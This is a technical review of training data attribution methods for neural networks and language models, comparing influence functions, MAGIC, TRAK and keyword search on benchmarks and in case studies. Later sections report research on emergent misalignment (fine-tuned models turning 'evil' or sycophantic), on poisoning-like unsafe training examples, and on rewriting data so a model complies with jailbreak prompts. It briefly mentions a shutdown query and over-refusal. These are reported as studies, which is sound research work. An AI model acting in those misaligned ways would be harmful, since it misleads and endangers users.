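1. Start from the finished model and calculate how the query's output responds to a small change in its parameters.
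2. Restore the state of training one step earlier, including the optimiser's running averages and the batch of examples.
3. Use the chain rule to calculate how the weight of each example in the batch affected the output through that step.
4. Use the chain rule again to calculate how the output responds to a small change in the earlier state.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 back to the start of training, then add up each example's contributions.

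Suppose a model has one parameter, which starts at 0, and each training step moves it halfway towards the number in that step's example. The model's output is the parameter's final value. If the examples are 10 and then 2, the parameter goes from 0 to 5 to 3.5. The second step lowered the parameter by 1.5, so the 2 has a score of −1.5. The first step raised it by 5, but the second step halved that effect, so the 10 has a score of 2.5.

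These scores predict single deletions exactly in this example. Removing the 10 gives a final value of 1, and removing the 2 gives 5. Removing both gives 0, a fall of 3.5, but the scores add up to a predicted fall of 1. An exact derivative can still poorly predict the effect of removing many examples at once, because it leaves out their interactions.

The backward steps use second derivatives, as Hara and colleagues' formula does, but require no inverse Hessian and don't assume training has converged. Storing every intermediate state would take too much memory, so REPLAY keeps a few and recomputes the rest. According to Bae and colleagues, the largest model to which anyone had previously applied exact differentiation through training had 300,000 parameters. Ilyas and Engstrom applied MAGIC to GPT-2, with 125 million parameters, and to Gemma-2B, Google's open language model with about two billion.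 They fine-tuned Gemma with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed.

MAGIC works only if training is smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights causes only a small change in the metagradient. Doubling a small change in one example's weight should then roughly double the change in the output. If training isn't smooth, the derivative may be correct for an infinitesimal change but useless for predicting the effect of deleting an example. Ilyas and Engstrom argue that in that case, no method that adds up scores for individual examples can predict well.

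Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, so researchers may have to adjust them before using MAGIC. For the language models, Ilyas and Engstrom added a small constant inside the square root in the Adam optimiser's update. Researchers can also train for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then can't attribute anything to the data used in those steps. MAGIC's results therefore apply to training procedures chosen or modified to be smooth, and an existing model may not have been trained that way.

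### Scores by setting

Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data and retrained with the same seed and order of examples. On CIFAR-10, they predicted the loss on 50 test images. They also fine-tuned Gemma on about 300,000 instructions and answers and predicted its loss on 32 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues later ran similar tests of MAGIC on CIFAR-10 and on a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on short stories (*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, 2026).

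The table lists two tests by Park and colleagues, then two each by Bae and colleagues, Ilyas and Engstrom, and Chen and colleagues. Only methods in the same row were tested in the same setting.

| Model and data | Share removed | Seeds per subset | Linear datamodeling score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 5 | TRAK 0.355; datamodels comparable with far more computation; TracIn and last-layer influence functions much lower |
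| Fine-tuned BERT, QNLI | 50% | 5 | TRAK and datamodels comparable; TracIn and last-layer influence functions much lower |
| Image classifier, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 20 | SOURCE above EK-FAC, TRAK and TracIn with one training run, but not highest with ten |
| Small network stopped early, clothing images | 50% | 10 | SOURCE above EK-FAC, TRAK and TracIn with one run or ten |
| Image classifier, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 1, fixed | MAGIC 0.96; better of TRAK and EK-FAC about 0.25 |
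| Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions | 1% | 1, fixed | MAGIC 0.97; TRAK and EK-FAC at chance |
| Image classifier, CIFAR-10 | 1%; 5% | 1, fixed | MAGIC 0.91; 0.78 |
| Small language model, fine-tuned on stories | 1%; 5% | 1, fixed | MAGIC 0.995; 0.996 |

MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size. TRAK's and EK-FAC's were off by more than an order of magnitude, which the LDS doesn't measure.

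None of these tests compares MAGIC with datamodels or SOURCE. The usual test for datamodels removes half the data, whereas Ilyas and Engstrom removed at most 20%, and MAGIC's accuracy fell as they removed more. TRAK's 0.355 and MAGIC's 0.96 therefore can't be compared.

In all its language-model tests, MAGIC attributes behaviour only to fine-tuning data. These may be easy cases, because a short run from pretrained parameters probably responds almost linearly to changes in the data. When the share of training data removed rose from 1% to 5%, MAGIC's score fell by 0.13 on CIFAR-10, where training started from scratch, but did not fall on the story model. Pretraining is far longer and starts from random parameters, so MAGIC's accuracy there is unknown.

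### Whether a fixed seed is fair to the other methods

When the seed is fixed, an example's effect depends partly on random details of that run, such as whether the example appeared in the last batch. MAGIC takes these details into account. TRAK averages over models trained on different halves of the data, so even a perfect version of it would miss these details and score below 1. EK-FAC uses the parameters of one model but doesn't account for the order of the examples. Ilyas and Engstrom don't estimate what a perfect predictor of averages would score, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 0.25 and 0.96 is due to the baselines' errors.

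Fixing the seed does have a practical justification, because the ordinary test hardly works when so little data is removed. If the effects of examples simply add up, the variance between random subsets is about 25 times smaller with 1% removed than with half removed. Scaling up Vary and colleagues' noise ratio for CIFAR-10 accordingly implies that a perfect predictor of averages would score only about 0.23 with five independent seeds per subset.

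A fairer comparison would average MAGIC's predictions over many seeds and score every method against averaged outputs, but Ilyas and Engstrom don't report one.

An unfair test is a less convincing explanation for the results on Gemma. Vary and colleagues found that random seeds matter much less in fine-tuning on text than in training on CIFAR-10, so a method that predicts averages well should have done better than chance. Both baselines may have failed for other reasons, such as fine-tuning having ended far from a minimum of the loss.

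### Many queries with few replays

Chen and colleagues looked for a way to use MAGIC without a separate replay for every query. Exact influence scores can be arranged in a table with a row for each query and a column for each training example. One replay normally produces one row, but because the derivative of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the derivatives, it can just as easily produce any weighted combination of rows.

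Chen and colleagues choose a limited number of combinations. After each replay, they run a forward pass through training to measure how strongly every query's row overlaps with the result. They then approximate each row by the closest mixture of the measured combinations.

They propose two ways to choose the combinations. MAGE is designed to minimise the total squared error in the table of scores, so it concentrates on queries with large influence scores. SPELL is designed to give a high average LDS, which depends only on the order of the scores within each row, so it first rescales the rows to give every query equal importance. The results table covers 500 queries and 50 replays. The LDS figures are for removing 1% of the data, and the errors are relative to the size of the full table of scores.

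| Choice of combinations | CIFAR-10, error | CIFAR-10, LDS | Stories, error | Stories, LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| SPELL | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Random combinations | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| 50 single queries | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| Near-ideal choice for LDS, using the full table | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Full MAGIC, 500 replays | – | 0.91 | – | 0.995 |

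SPELL is the best practical choice for LDS, but it loses most of MAGIC's accuracy. With 100 replays, it reaches an LDS of 0.45 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on the stories. Choosing the combinations better wouldn't help much, since even combinations chosen using the full table reach only 0.39 on CIFAR-10 with 50 replays. The influence scores of different queries evidently have too little in common for 50 measurements to summarise 500 rows.

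Someone who cares about 50 particular queries should therefore run MAGIC on those. In the test with 50 single queries, those 50 would keep the full score of about 0.91, which implies an average of about 0.15 for the other 450. Chen and colleagues didn't test TRAK or EK-FAC, so it is also unknown whether SPELL handles many queries better than those two methods.

### Theory as a guide to design

If the classical formula is the right starting point, a more accurate Hessian should give better attributions, but a better approximation to the wrong quantity might not help. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Better Hessians Matter*, using a controlled classification task small enough to study each approximation separately. Better approximations to the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores. Most of the loss in quality came from K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues, which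 EK-FAC corrects. This supports the theory-guided choice, though it doesn't show that the improvement carries over to large language models.

Tests on image generators gave the opposite result. A diffusion model's training loss is the squared difference between the noise added to an image and the model's prediction of that noise. TRAK's derivation calls for the gradient of that loss. In *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023) instead used the gradient of the squared size of the predicted noise, ignoring the actual noise. They had no theoretical justification for this, but their method, D-TRAK, beat earlier ones by a large margin, both on LDS and when they removed top-ranked images and retrained. They concluded that relying on theoretical assumptions can make attribution worse when training is non-convex.

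D-TRAK keeps TRAK's inverse matrix and changes only the gradients, so its success isn't evidence against using curvature. The change had no theoretical justification, but it beat a rough version of the theory. In *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, Mlodozeniec, Eschenhagen and colleagues (2024) derived a more careful Gauss–Newton approximation specifically for diffusion models. It outperformed earlier methods, including D-TRAK, on the same kinds of test and without method-specific tuning.

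*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* argues on theoretical grounds that the error from TRAK's straight-line approximation can be as large as the influence itself, so TRAK can't reliably rank examples with similar influence, though strongly influential examples still stand out. This fits Park and colleagues' results, in which TRAK found examples worth removing but its individual scores matched those from datamodels poorly.

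The analysis also predicts that compressing gradients too far destroys this separation. Compressing *d* parameters to *k* numbers multiplies the scores of influential examples by about *k/d* and those of unrelated examples by about *√(k/d)*, which is a smaller reduction. In a simulation with 200 parameters, the paper divides the 5th-percentile score among examples identical to the query by the 95th-percentile score among unrelated ones. A ratio above 1 means that the two groups are mostly separate.

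| Scores | Ratio |
|---|---|
| True influence | 1.66 |
| Straight-line approximation | 1.49 |
| Compressed to 75% of the parameters | 1.42 |
| Compressed to 50% | 1.11 |
| Compressed to 25% | 0.89 |
| Compressed to 10% | 0.42 |

TRAK still worked when Park and colleagues compressed the gradients of a CIFAR-10 network with millions of parameters to at most 20,000 numbers, a far smaller fraction of the original size than any in the simulation. The proofs don't cover that network because it had far more parameters than training examples, so the retraining tests are a better guide here.

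### Agreement between methods

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* tested whether 12 methods rank training examples in nearly the same order, in which case the choice between them would hardly matter. The study fine-tuned seven language models of up to 8 billion parameters with LoRA on five data sets and had every method score 1,000 random training documents for each query. The methods used gradients, the model's internal representations, a separate text-embedding model or shared words.

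Rankings from different families of methods had little in common. Even within the gradient family, the average correlation between plain gradient similarity and a version with an inverse Hessian was negligible. An earlier comparison on BERT models had found much closer agreement.

The study also reports that gradient similarity can predict the Hessian-based method's choices fairly well. The test was to pick which of two random documents the Hessian-based method scores higher. With gradients rescaled as in the Adam optimiser, gradient similarity picked correctly about 67% to 76% of the time on four data sets and 56% of the time on the fifth, compared with 50% for guessing. The study interprets this to mean that the two methods agree on the relative importance of individual documents, even though they disagree on the full ranking.

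A less reassuring explanation is that the two rankings agree for some queries and partly reverse each other for the rest. This would produce a near-zero average correlation but still allow good predictions, because the test fits a separate weight for each query and the weight can be negative. Even a method that exactly reversed another's ranking would count as a perfect predictor. Curvature can cause such reversals, as it did in the two-direction example. For someone tracing a model's behaviour, this would be a serious disagreement about which documents encouraged an output and which discouraged it.

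The study didn't retrain any models with documents removed, so it can't show which ranking is more accurate. Its Hessian-based method also used a cruder approximation than EK-FAC. Most of the 1,000 random documents probably have almost no effect on a given query. If so, much of each ranking is noise, and even the rankings from two good methods would correlate weakly over the full list.

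## Experiments in which the relevant training data is known

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) doesn't show whether the texts at the top of a method's list have anything to do with the query. To check that, researchers need queries whose relevant training texts they already know. One way to get them is to withhold data:

1. Choose a property that some training texts have, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and train a second model without any of those texts.
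2. Keep the queries that the full model gets right and the second model gets wrong. For these, the withheld texts seem to have made the difference.
3. Have the attribution method rank the full model's training data for each remaining query, and count the withheld texts near the top.

Unlike an LDS test, this experiment removes a whole group of related texts at once. It shows only that the texts have an effect together, so a text with the property may have had no effect of its own.

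### Withholding grammar and facts

Sindlinger and colleagues ran this experiment in 2026 on GPT-2-type models, which they trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. They tested gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC, with BM25 as the baseline. For grammar, each query was a minimal pair, meaning two nearly identical sentences of which only one is grammatical. The pairs covered four constructions:

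- **Reflexives:** "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself".
- **Negative polarity items**, which need a negation or similar context: "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore".
- **Quantifiers after "there":** "There are few cars", not "There are all cars".
- **Wh-islands**, where a question word must stay next to its noun: "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?"

They scored each training sentence by its influence on the grammatical sentence minus its influence on the ungrammatical one, which cancels whatever the two have in common. The table gives results for 5.6 billion tokens. The last three columns give the share of each method's top ten sentences that contained the construction, averaged over the pairs that only the full model got right.

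| Construction | Accuracy, full data | Accuracy, sentences withheld | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 12% | 20% | 30% |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 77% | 78% | 86% |
| Wh-islands | 58.7% | 44.5% | 37% | 15% | 50% |

K-FAC did best on all four, beating gradient similarity by between 9 and 18 percentage points. This is better evidence for the value of curvature than the earlier comparisons on language models, because all three methods here scaled gradients to unit length, while the gradient baseline in the earlier work often had no normalisation.

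BM25 found reflexives perfectly, matched K-FAC on wh-islands and did worse on the other two. Its perfect score was almost inevitable because the two sentences in a reflexive pair differ only in a word such as "himself", and Sindlinger and colleagues had identified the relevant training sentences by searching for such words. For "I'm not playing anymore", the word that differs is "not", which gives little information about where "anymore" can appear.

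The facts came from BEAR, a test in which a model ranks possible answers to statements such as "The capital of Poland is". A fact counted as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first for all three wordings of the statement. Sindlinger and colleagues withheld every sentence that named both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and sentences that named only one, unless the name was very common. TrackStar found the most fact-bearing sentences and K-FAC came close, but such sentences made up at most 35% of the top ten results for a model trained on Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. BM25 did worse than either method at its best, partly because subtracting the score for a wrong answer left it searching for little more than the right answer's name. Its results improved substantially when it searched for the correct statement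 alone.

Someone tracing an ordinary output may not have a suitable incorrect version whose influence scores can be subtracted. Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone worked nearly as well as subtracting for facts, wh-islands and quantifiers, but it found far fewer relevant sentences for reflexives and negative polarity items.

Adding the eigenvalue correction that turns K-FAC into EK-FAC made almost no difference. On a smaller pool of 500,000 sentences per construction, the average top-ten share rose from 55.9% to 56.1%, and the two versions' scores had a rank correlation of at least 0.97. In the classification task that Hong and colleagues studied, by contrast, K-FAC's uncorrected eigenvalues caused most of the loss in quality. How the curvature was applied mattered more. Scores from Grosse and colleagues' query batching had a rank correlation of only 0.20 to 0.75 with scores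 from compressed gradients, although the top-ten share was never more than 6 percentage points below the best. That comparison used only 16 pairs per construction.

**Reliability of the answer key.** In a hand-checked sample, only 62% of the sentences the wh-island filter flagged were really wh-islands, and the filter missed 38% of the real ones. Training randomness adds uncertainty, because Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model per condition and shuffled the data differently each time. On Wikipedia, the model lost 261 facts when they withheld the sentences, but it gained 158 others. They suggest that withholding removed competing answers, so that the model could answer "Prague" for the Czech Republic once "Warsaw" no longer competed with it. If the gains were instead due to chance, many of the losses probably were too, and a method that didn't trace those facts to the withheld sentences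 may have been correct.

The recovery rates also depend on what counts as learning. When Sindlinger and colleagues adjusted the models' scores for sentence length, K-FAC's recovery rate rose from 30% to 46% for reflexives and fell from 51% to 28% for negative polarity items, where only eight pairs remained. The ranking of the three methods stayed the same for every construction, so it is more trustworthy than the rates.

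### Sentences that help indirectly

Many of K-FAC's apparent misses were related to the query. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive but does contain a pronoun that agrees with its subject. For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences named only one half of the fact, and 19% named both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to unit scaling, because it gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

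Counting such sentences as errors assumes that only texts with the property can teach it. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested that assumption by removing influential sentences that lacked the property. They trained five small language models on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and used EK-FAC to rank the sentences by influence for each of 15 grammatical constructions. For each construction, they used hand-written rules to find the sentences without it and selected the 60,000 most influential of these. They retrained each model without those 60,000, keeping the same starting parameters and the same order for the remaining data, and tested it on minimal pairs that they had not used for the ranking.

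Accuracy fell further for every construction in all five models than it did after removing 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The extra fall ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences that BM25 ranked highest lowered accuracy less, so shared vocabulary doesn't explain the effect.

The effect was also specific to each construction. Removing a construction's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points for removing another construction's. The influential sentences often had part of the relevant structure. For example, one influential sentence for reflexives in sentences with a relative clause was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has a reflexive but no relative clause.

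For the five constructions with enough examples, Dai and colleagues also removed 60,000 sentences that did contain the construction, and accuracy fell less. This doesn't mean that direct examples teach less, because they chose these sentences at random rather than by influence and left other direct examples in the training data.

The largest falls were mostly for constructions that the models had barely learned, such as one where they scored 31% and guessing would give 50%. The test pairs also came from the same templates as the pairs used for ranking, so part of the effect may be specific to those templates. Even so, this is some of the strongest evidence that influence functions can find texts that affect a language model trained from scratch. It doesn't show that curvature is necessary, because Dai and colleagues didn't remove the sentences that plain gradient similarity would have chosen.

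### Tracing facts

Fact tracing is a way to compare methods without withholding training data. The task is to find the training texts that taught a model a fact, and any text that states the fact usually counts as correct. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* introduced this task in 2022. Its experiments focused on facts that the language model mT5 got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. Each method had to pick out the fine-tuning sentences that stated the fact from a pool that also contained up to 300 distractors, including the 100 ranked highest by BM25, a keyword-search method.

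The main measure was mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct text. A method scores 1 if it always ranks a correct text first, and 0.5 if the first correct text is always second. BM25 scored 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the best version of TracIn, 0.64 for similarity of internal representations and 0.68 for the two combined. The small pool could only help the methods that use the model, since it left out most of the texts they might have ranked above the correct ones.

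BM25 led on real facts, but the order reversed on invented facts about numbered entities, where TracIn scored 1.00, representation similarity 0.996 and BM25 0.88. The entities' names switched between forms such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity" so that the query and its source shared fewer words. Word overlap therefore explains part of BM25's lead on real facts. Pretraining may explain another part, because mT5 had already been trained on Wikipedia and sometimes had little left to learn during fine-tuning, which left only small gradients to trace.

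Retrieval also looks easier when the candidate pool is small. When Chang and colleagues tested TRAK with 300 distractors per fact, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.40, but it fell to 0.001 when they searched all 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences.

The main comparison used an 8-billion-parameter model and measured how often at least one of a method's top ten texts stated the fact. One of the baselines, Gecko, is a separate model that compares texts by meaning.

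| Ranking method | Fact stated in top ten, Wikipedia sentences | Fact stated in top ten, full pretraining data |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.3% | 84.5% |
| Gecko | 79.4% | 82.6% |
| Unit-length gradients with optimiser correction | 41.3% | 39.3% |
| TrackStar | 49.6% | 51.5% |

The search methods, BM25 and Gecko, were far better than TrackStar at finding texts that state a fact, but the texts they found changed the model less. The tail-patch test measures this change by training the finished model for one more step on a text. TrackStar's texts raised the probability of the right answer more than twice as much as BM25's, and Gecko's raised it even less than BM25's. Wikipedia sentences known to state the fact raised it by only 0.52 percentage points on average, compared with 0.90 for TrackStar's texts.

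TrackStar's advantage over unit-length gradients in finding facts came from mixing gradients from the queries into its curvature matrix. Adding an ordinary curvature matrix, estimated from training data alone, left the Wikipedia figure at 40.6%, so curvature in general doesn't seem to explain the advantage.

Chang and colleagues examined the passages TrackStar retrieved that did not state the fact in question. Many mentioned the answer or part of a name. When the model correctly completed a sentence saying that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have guessed an Ethiopian city from the first name. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, one passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which supports the answer without stating it. Other passages were irrelevant, such as a podcast announcement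 retrieved for a query about the founding of Cadillac in Detroit.

TrackStar found passages stating the relevant fact more often for larger models, but EK-FAC found them less often for the larger of the two models that Ruis and colleagues studied (for 30% of factual questions, compared with 55% for the smaller model). That difference may come from the questions, since the two models shared only 16 of their 40 questions. Ruis and colleagues also chose the questions so that each model got half of them wrong, and failing to find the correct answer is less surprising for those questions.

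### Comparisons with simple baselines

Which method performs best can depend on which training examples count as the correct sources. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) ran the same methods on two fact-tracing tests in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution in language models. One test used real facts from the 2022 benchmark. For the other, they fine-tuned models on factual statements in which they had consistently swapped some answers, for example replacing "Italy" with "Canada". After training on the false statement that caciocavallo cheese comes from Canada, a model might say that Pietro Ferrero died in Canada. The correct sources were training examples with the same swap, which shared few words with the query.

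The table shows the share of correct sources in each method's top 50 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Method | Real facts | Swapped answers |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.86 | 0.24 |
| Representation similarity | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| Unit-length gradients | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| LESS | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| EK-FAC | 0.09 | 0.49 |

BM25, which had been far ahead, came last. EK-FAC did only slightly better than the plain dot product and worse than unit-length gradients on both tests, so scaling the gradients helped more than estimating curvature, as it had for TrackStar. Jiao and colleagues didn't normalise EK-FAC's scores, so it's unclear whether combining normalisation with curvature estimates would have done better. On an 8-billion-parameter model, representation similarity found as many of the swapped sources as unit-length gradients did, without computing any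 gradients.

Simple baselines also did well on more practical tasks. Jiao and colleagues used each method to choose fine-tuning data for three benchmarks. LESS and unit-length gradients did worse than the average of three random selections on every benchmark, while a weighted form of representation similarity matched or beat that average on all three. The differences were small, and the random selections varied by up to 1.5 points.

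In another task, Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations and tested how well each method could find them. Wildguard, a ready-made safety classifier, scored 0.83 on a scale where 1 means ranking every unsafe example above every harmless one. On two small models, LESS scored about 0.70 and EK-FAC about 0.6. The researchers then added polite refusals of dangerous requests to the harmless data. LESS's score fell to about 0.5 and EK-FAC's to just over 0.3, while Wildguard's hardly changed. The attribution methods had apparently responded more to the subject and style of a request than to whether the reply was safe.

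Retraining reversed the ranking of LESS and BM25. On the real-facts test with the 8-billion-parameter model, LESS's top 50 contained only 4% of the fact-stating texts, compared with 87% for BM25. But when Jiao and colleagues removed each method's top ten texts and retrained, the model answered correctly 29% of the time without LESS's choices and 39% of the time without BM25's. The two smaller models showed the same pattern. Unlike a tail-patch, retraining measures the effect of leaving the texts out of training. Pretraining may explain part of the result, because a model that has already learned a fact can answer correctly without a fine-tuning example that states it.

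The equivalent test for unsafe examples is less convincing. Removing the examples LESS ranked highest often made models safer than removing those ranked highest by the better detectors, but the measurements look noisy. On the 8-billion-parameter model, representation similarity identified the unsafe examples almost perfectly, but after retraining without its top 30, the model gave fully harmful replies to 74% of the requests in one test set, up from 60%.

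### Whether a text that states the fact is the right answer

A model can learn a fact without reading a text that states it. In the 2022 benchmark paper's example, a model might learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that mentions only Honolulu. Sindlinger and colleagues' retraining results suggest that such indirect learning is common. Their Wikipedia model learned 659 of the facts they tested. They then removed every sentence they could find that named both halves of a fact and retrained the model, which still got 398 of the 659 right (60%). They probably missed some sentences with unusual spellings or aliases, and a model can sometimes guess a person's nationality from their name. But for many of these facts, the model evidently didn't need the sentences that a fact-tracing benchmark would count as the only correct answers.

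A model can also learn a fact from a text that has almost no measurable influence, if many other texts state the same fact. A tail-patch adds another distortion because it applies a training step to a finished model, which may already have learned from the text. The small rise from fact-stating sentences in Chang and colleagues' test therefore doesn't prove that the model learned those facts elsewhere. The test also suits gradient methods, since they estimate the effect of such a step.

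Checking a claim or crediting a publisher requires a text that supports the statement, and BM25 usually finds one with little computation. But this search doesn't show what would change the model, and it can fail completely when no training text contains the model's mistake. Chang and colleagues traced 1,592 answers from their largest model that the benchmark had marked wrong. For 28.5% of them, TrackStar's top ten included a passage that stated the model's answer, often because that answer was also correct. For example, the benchmark expected "comedian" as Ricky Gervais's occupation, and the model said "actor". For most of the rest, TrackStar found only partial matches, which suggests that the model had guessed from names and other associations. None of these partial matches states the error, so the only way to confirm that they caused it is to remove them and retrain.

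## Case studies that trace model behaviour to training data

In 2026 several research teams ranked training data by influence to try to explain or change a behaviour of practical interest. They checked the rankings by altering the top-ranked examples and training the model again. Grosse and colleagues had earlier only read the top-ranked texts for their 52-billion-parameter model's shutdown query.

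### Replacing the query with a concept

Studies of language models usually trace the loss on one particular response. Every word of the response contributes to this loss, so its gradient mixes the trait of interest with grammar, format and incidental subjects. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that recommended violence when someone asked about revenge, in a reply that also mentioned identity verification, privacy and freedom of speech. They grouped the training examples using a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into features that people can label. Under ordinary influence functions, the most influential features had labels such as legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences.

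Kowal and colleagues replace the loss with a measure of the trait itself. Earlier research had found directions in a model's activations (the values that its layers compute) that correspond to traits such as "evil" or sycophancy. If *a(x)* is the list of activations at one layer for a text *x*, and *v* is the trait's direction, then *v · a(x)* measures how strongly the trait is present. Leaving out its sign, the new score for a training example *z* is

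*∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)*.

The inverse Hessian still comes from EK-FAC, so any improvement over ordinary influence functions comes from the choice of query. For the revenge question, the top features now concerned slavery and oppression, conspiracy theories, and crime.

Two cheaper methods follow from this formula by successive simplification:

1. Replace the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix.
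2. Ignore how the parameters connect the activations on the training example to those on the query. What remains is the dot product of *v* and the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations.
3. Estimate that gradient from the difference between the activations for the training response and for the model's own response to the same prompt. This gives Projection Difference, a method that other researchers had already proposed.
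4. Leave out the model's own response. This gives Vector Filter, which needs only the activations for the training response.

Suppose one training response measures 3.0 along the trait's direction, and the model's own answer to the same prompt measures 2.8. A second training response measures 1.0, and the model's own answer to that prompt measures −1.0. Vector Filter ranks the first response higher, by 3.0 to 1.0. Projection Difference subtracts the value for the model's own answer, so it ranks the second higher, by 2.0 to 0.2. The model already answers the first prompt in much the same way, so training on that response would change it little.

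Kowal and colleagues tested all four methods on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on data that is bad in one narrow way starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on political opinions, medical advice, code or maths problems. Half the answers in each data set were good and half were bad. They then removed the examples that each method ranked highest, retrained, and had a language model rate the retrained model for evil or sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 100.

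Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on every data set and for both traits. The methods that need less compute often matched or beat influence functions, and Projection Difference reduced Qwen's sycophancy the most on the opinions and medical data. But these methods were unreliable when the training data was only distantly related to the trait. On the maths data, where the bad examples were wrong solutions to school problems, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find the examples that made the model evil.

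Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with Vector Filter, 142 with Projection Difference, 1,161 with influence functions and 1,170 with Concept Influence. The times for influence functions and Concept Influence exclude estimating the curvature.

The methods that take less compute drop both the parameter gradients and the curvature, so the maths result can't establish whether curvature matters most when the link between data and behaviour is indirect. Testing a version that kept the gradients and dropped only the Hessian would have separated the two effects. The experiment also didn't test a language model that reads the examples, although someone could spot much of the bad data by reading it. One of the medical answers, for instance, recommends skipping every third dose of insulin.

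The most practical test used OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which about 2–3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that Vector Filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. This was the best result of any method, including those that used curvature. Some of the reduction may come from training on less data, since the evil score tended to rise with the amount of data.

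### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same examples

Kowal and colleagues changed the models' behaviour by filtering data, but other researchers had found that removing influential examples from language-model training often worked no better than removing random ones. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether this was because influence functions chose the wrong examples or because deleting the examples was the wrong way to use them.

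The behaviour they studied was abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer, such as when artificial intelligence will take over the world. They used EK-FAC to rank fine-tuning examples by their influence on 300 suitable refusals, then selected the top and bottom 2.5%. The top examples should encourage abstention and the bottom ones should discourage it. For four models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters, they retrained from the same starting point, with the data in the same order, after making one of four changes to the selected examples:

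- deleting them
- doubling their weight
- keeping the questions but replacing the answers with refusals
- keeping the questions but replacing the answers with attempts to answer

They made the same changes to randomly chosen examples for comparison.

Deletion and doubling had weak, unstable effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction, and other weights worked no better. Rewriting had large effects in the intended direction. OLMo2-1B originally abstained on 35% of unanswerable questions, which rose to 49% after rewriting the bottom-ranked examples as refusals, 43% after rewriting the top-ranked ones and 39% after rewriting random ones. Qwen3.5-2B's rate rose from 48% to 63% with the bottom-ranked examples and 56% with the top-ranked ones, but did not change with random ones. Both models also refused more questions that they should have answered.

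In these two models, rewriting the bottom-ranked examples, which had discouraged abstention, worked best. One likely reason is that this replaces answers that discourage abstention with ones that encourage it, whereas many of the top-ranked examples already contained refusals. When Luo and colleagues recalculated the influence scores with the new answers, the scores of the bottom-ranked examples rose the most, from negative to positive.

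They repeated the experiment with refusals of dangerous requests, using OLMo2-7B. The table shows results on two sets of harmful prompts. Higher scores mean safer behaviour.

| Change to the data | Examples changed | Jailbreak prompts | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.792 | 0.841 |
| Rewritten as refusals | Top-ranked | 0.880 | 0.859 |
| | Bottom-ranked | 0.831 | 0.838 |
| | Random | 0.795 | 0.844 |
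| Rewritten to comply | Top-ranked | 0.334 | 0.416 |
| | Bottom-ranked | 0.471 | 0.584 |
| | Random | 0.346 | 0.631 |
| Weight doubled | Top-ranked | 0.779 | 0.816 |
| | Bottom-ranked | 0.784 | 0.863 |
| | Random | 0.793 | 0.853 |
| Deleted | Top-ranked | 0.784 | 0.825 |
| | Bottom-ranked | 0.784 | 0.825 |
| | Random | 0.763 | 0.806 |

Rewriting again had the largest effects, but the choice of examples didn't always matter. On the jailbreak prompts, rewriting random examples to comply did about as much damage as rewriting top-ranked ones. Rewriting the top-ranked examples as refusals also lowered the model's score on XSTest, a test for excessive refusal, from 0.516 to 0.252. Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to over-refusal, but that may not fully explain it, because rewriting the same examples to comply also lowered the score to 0.252.

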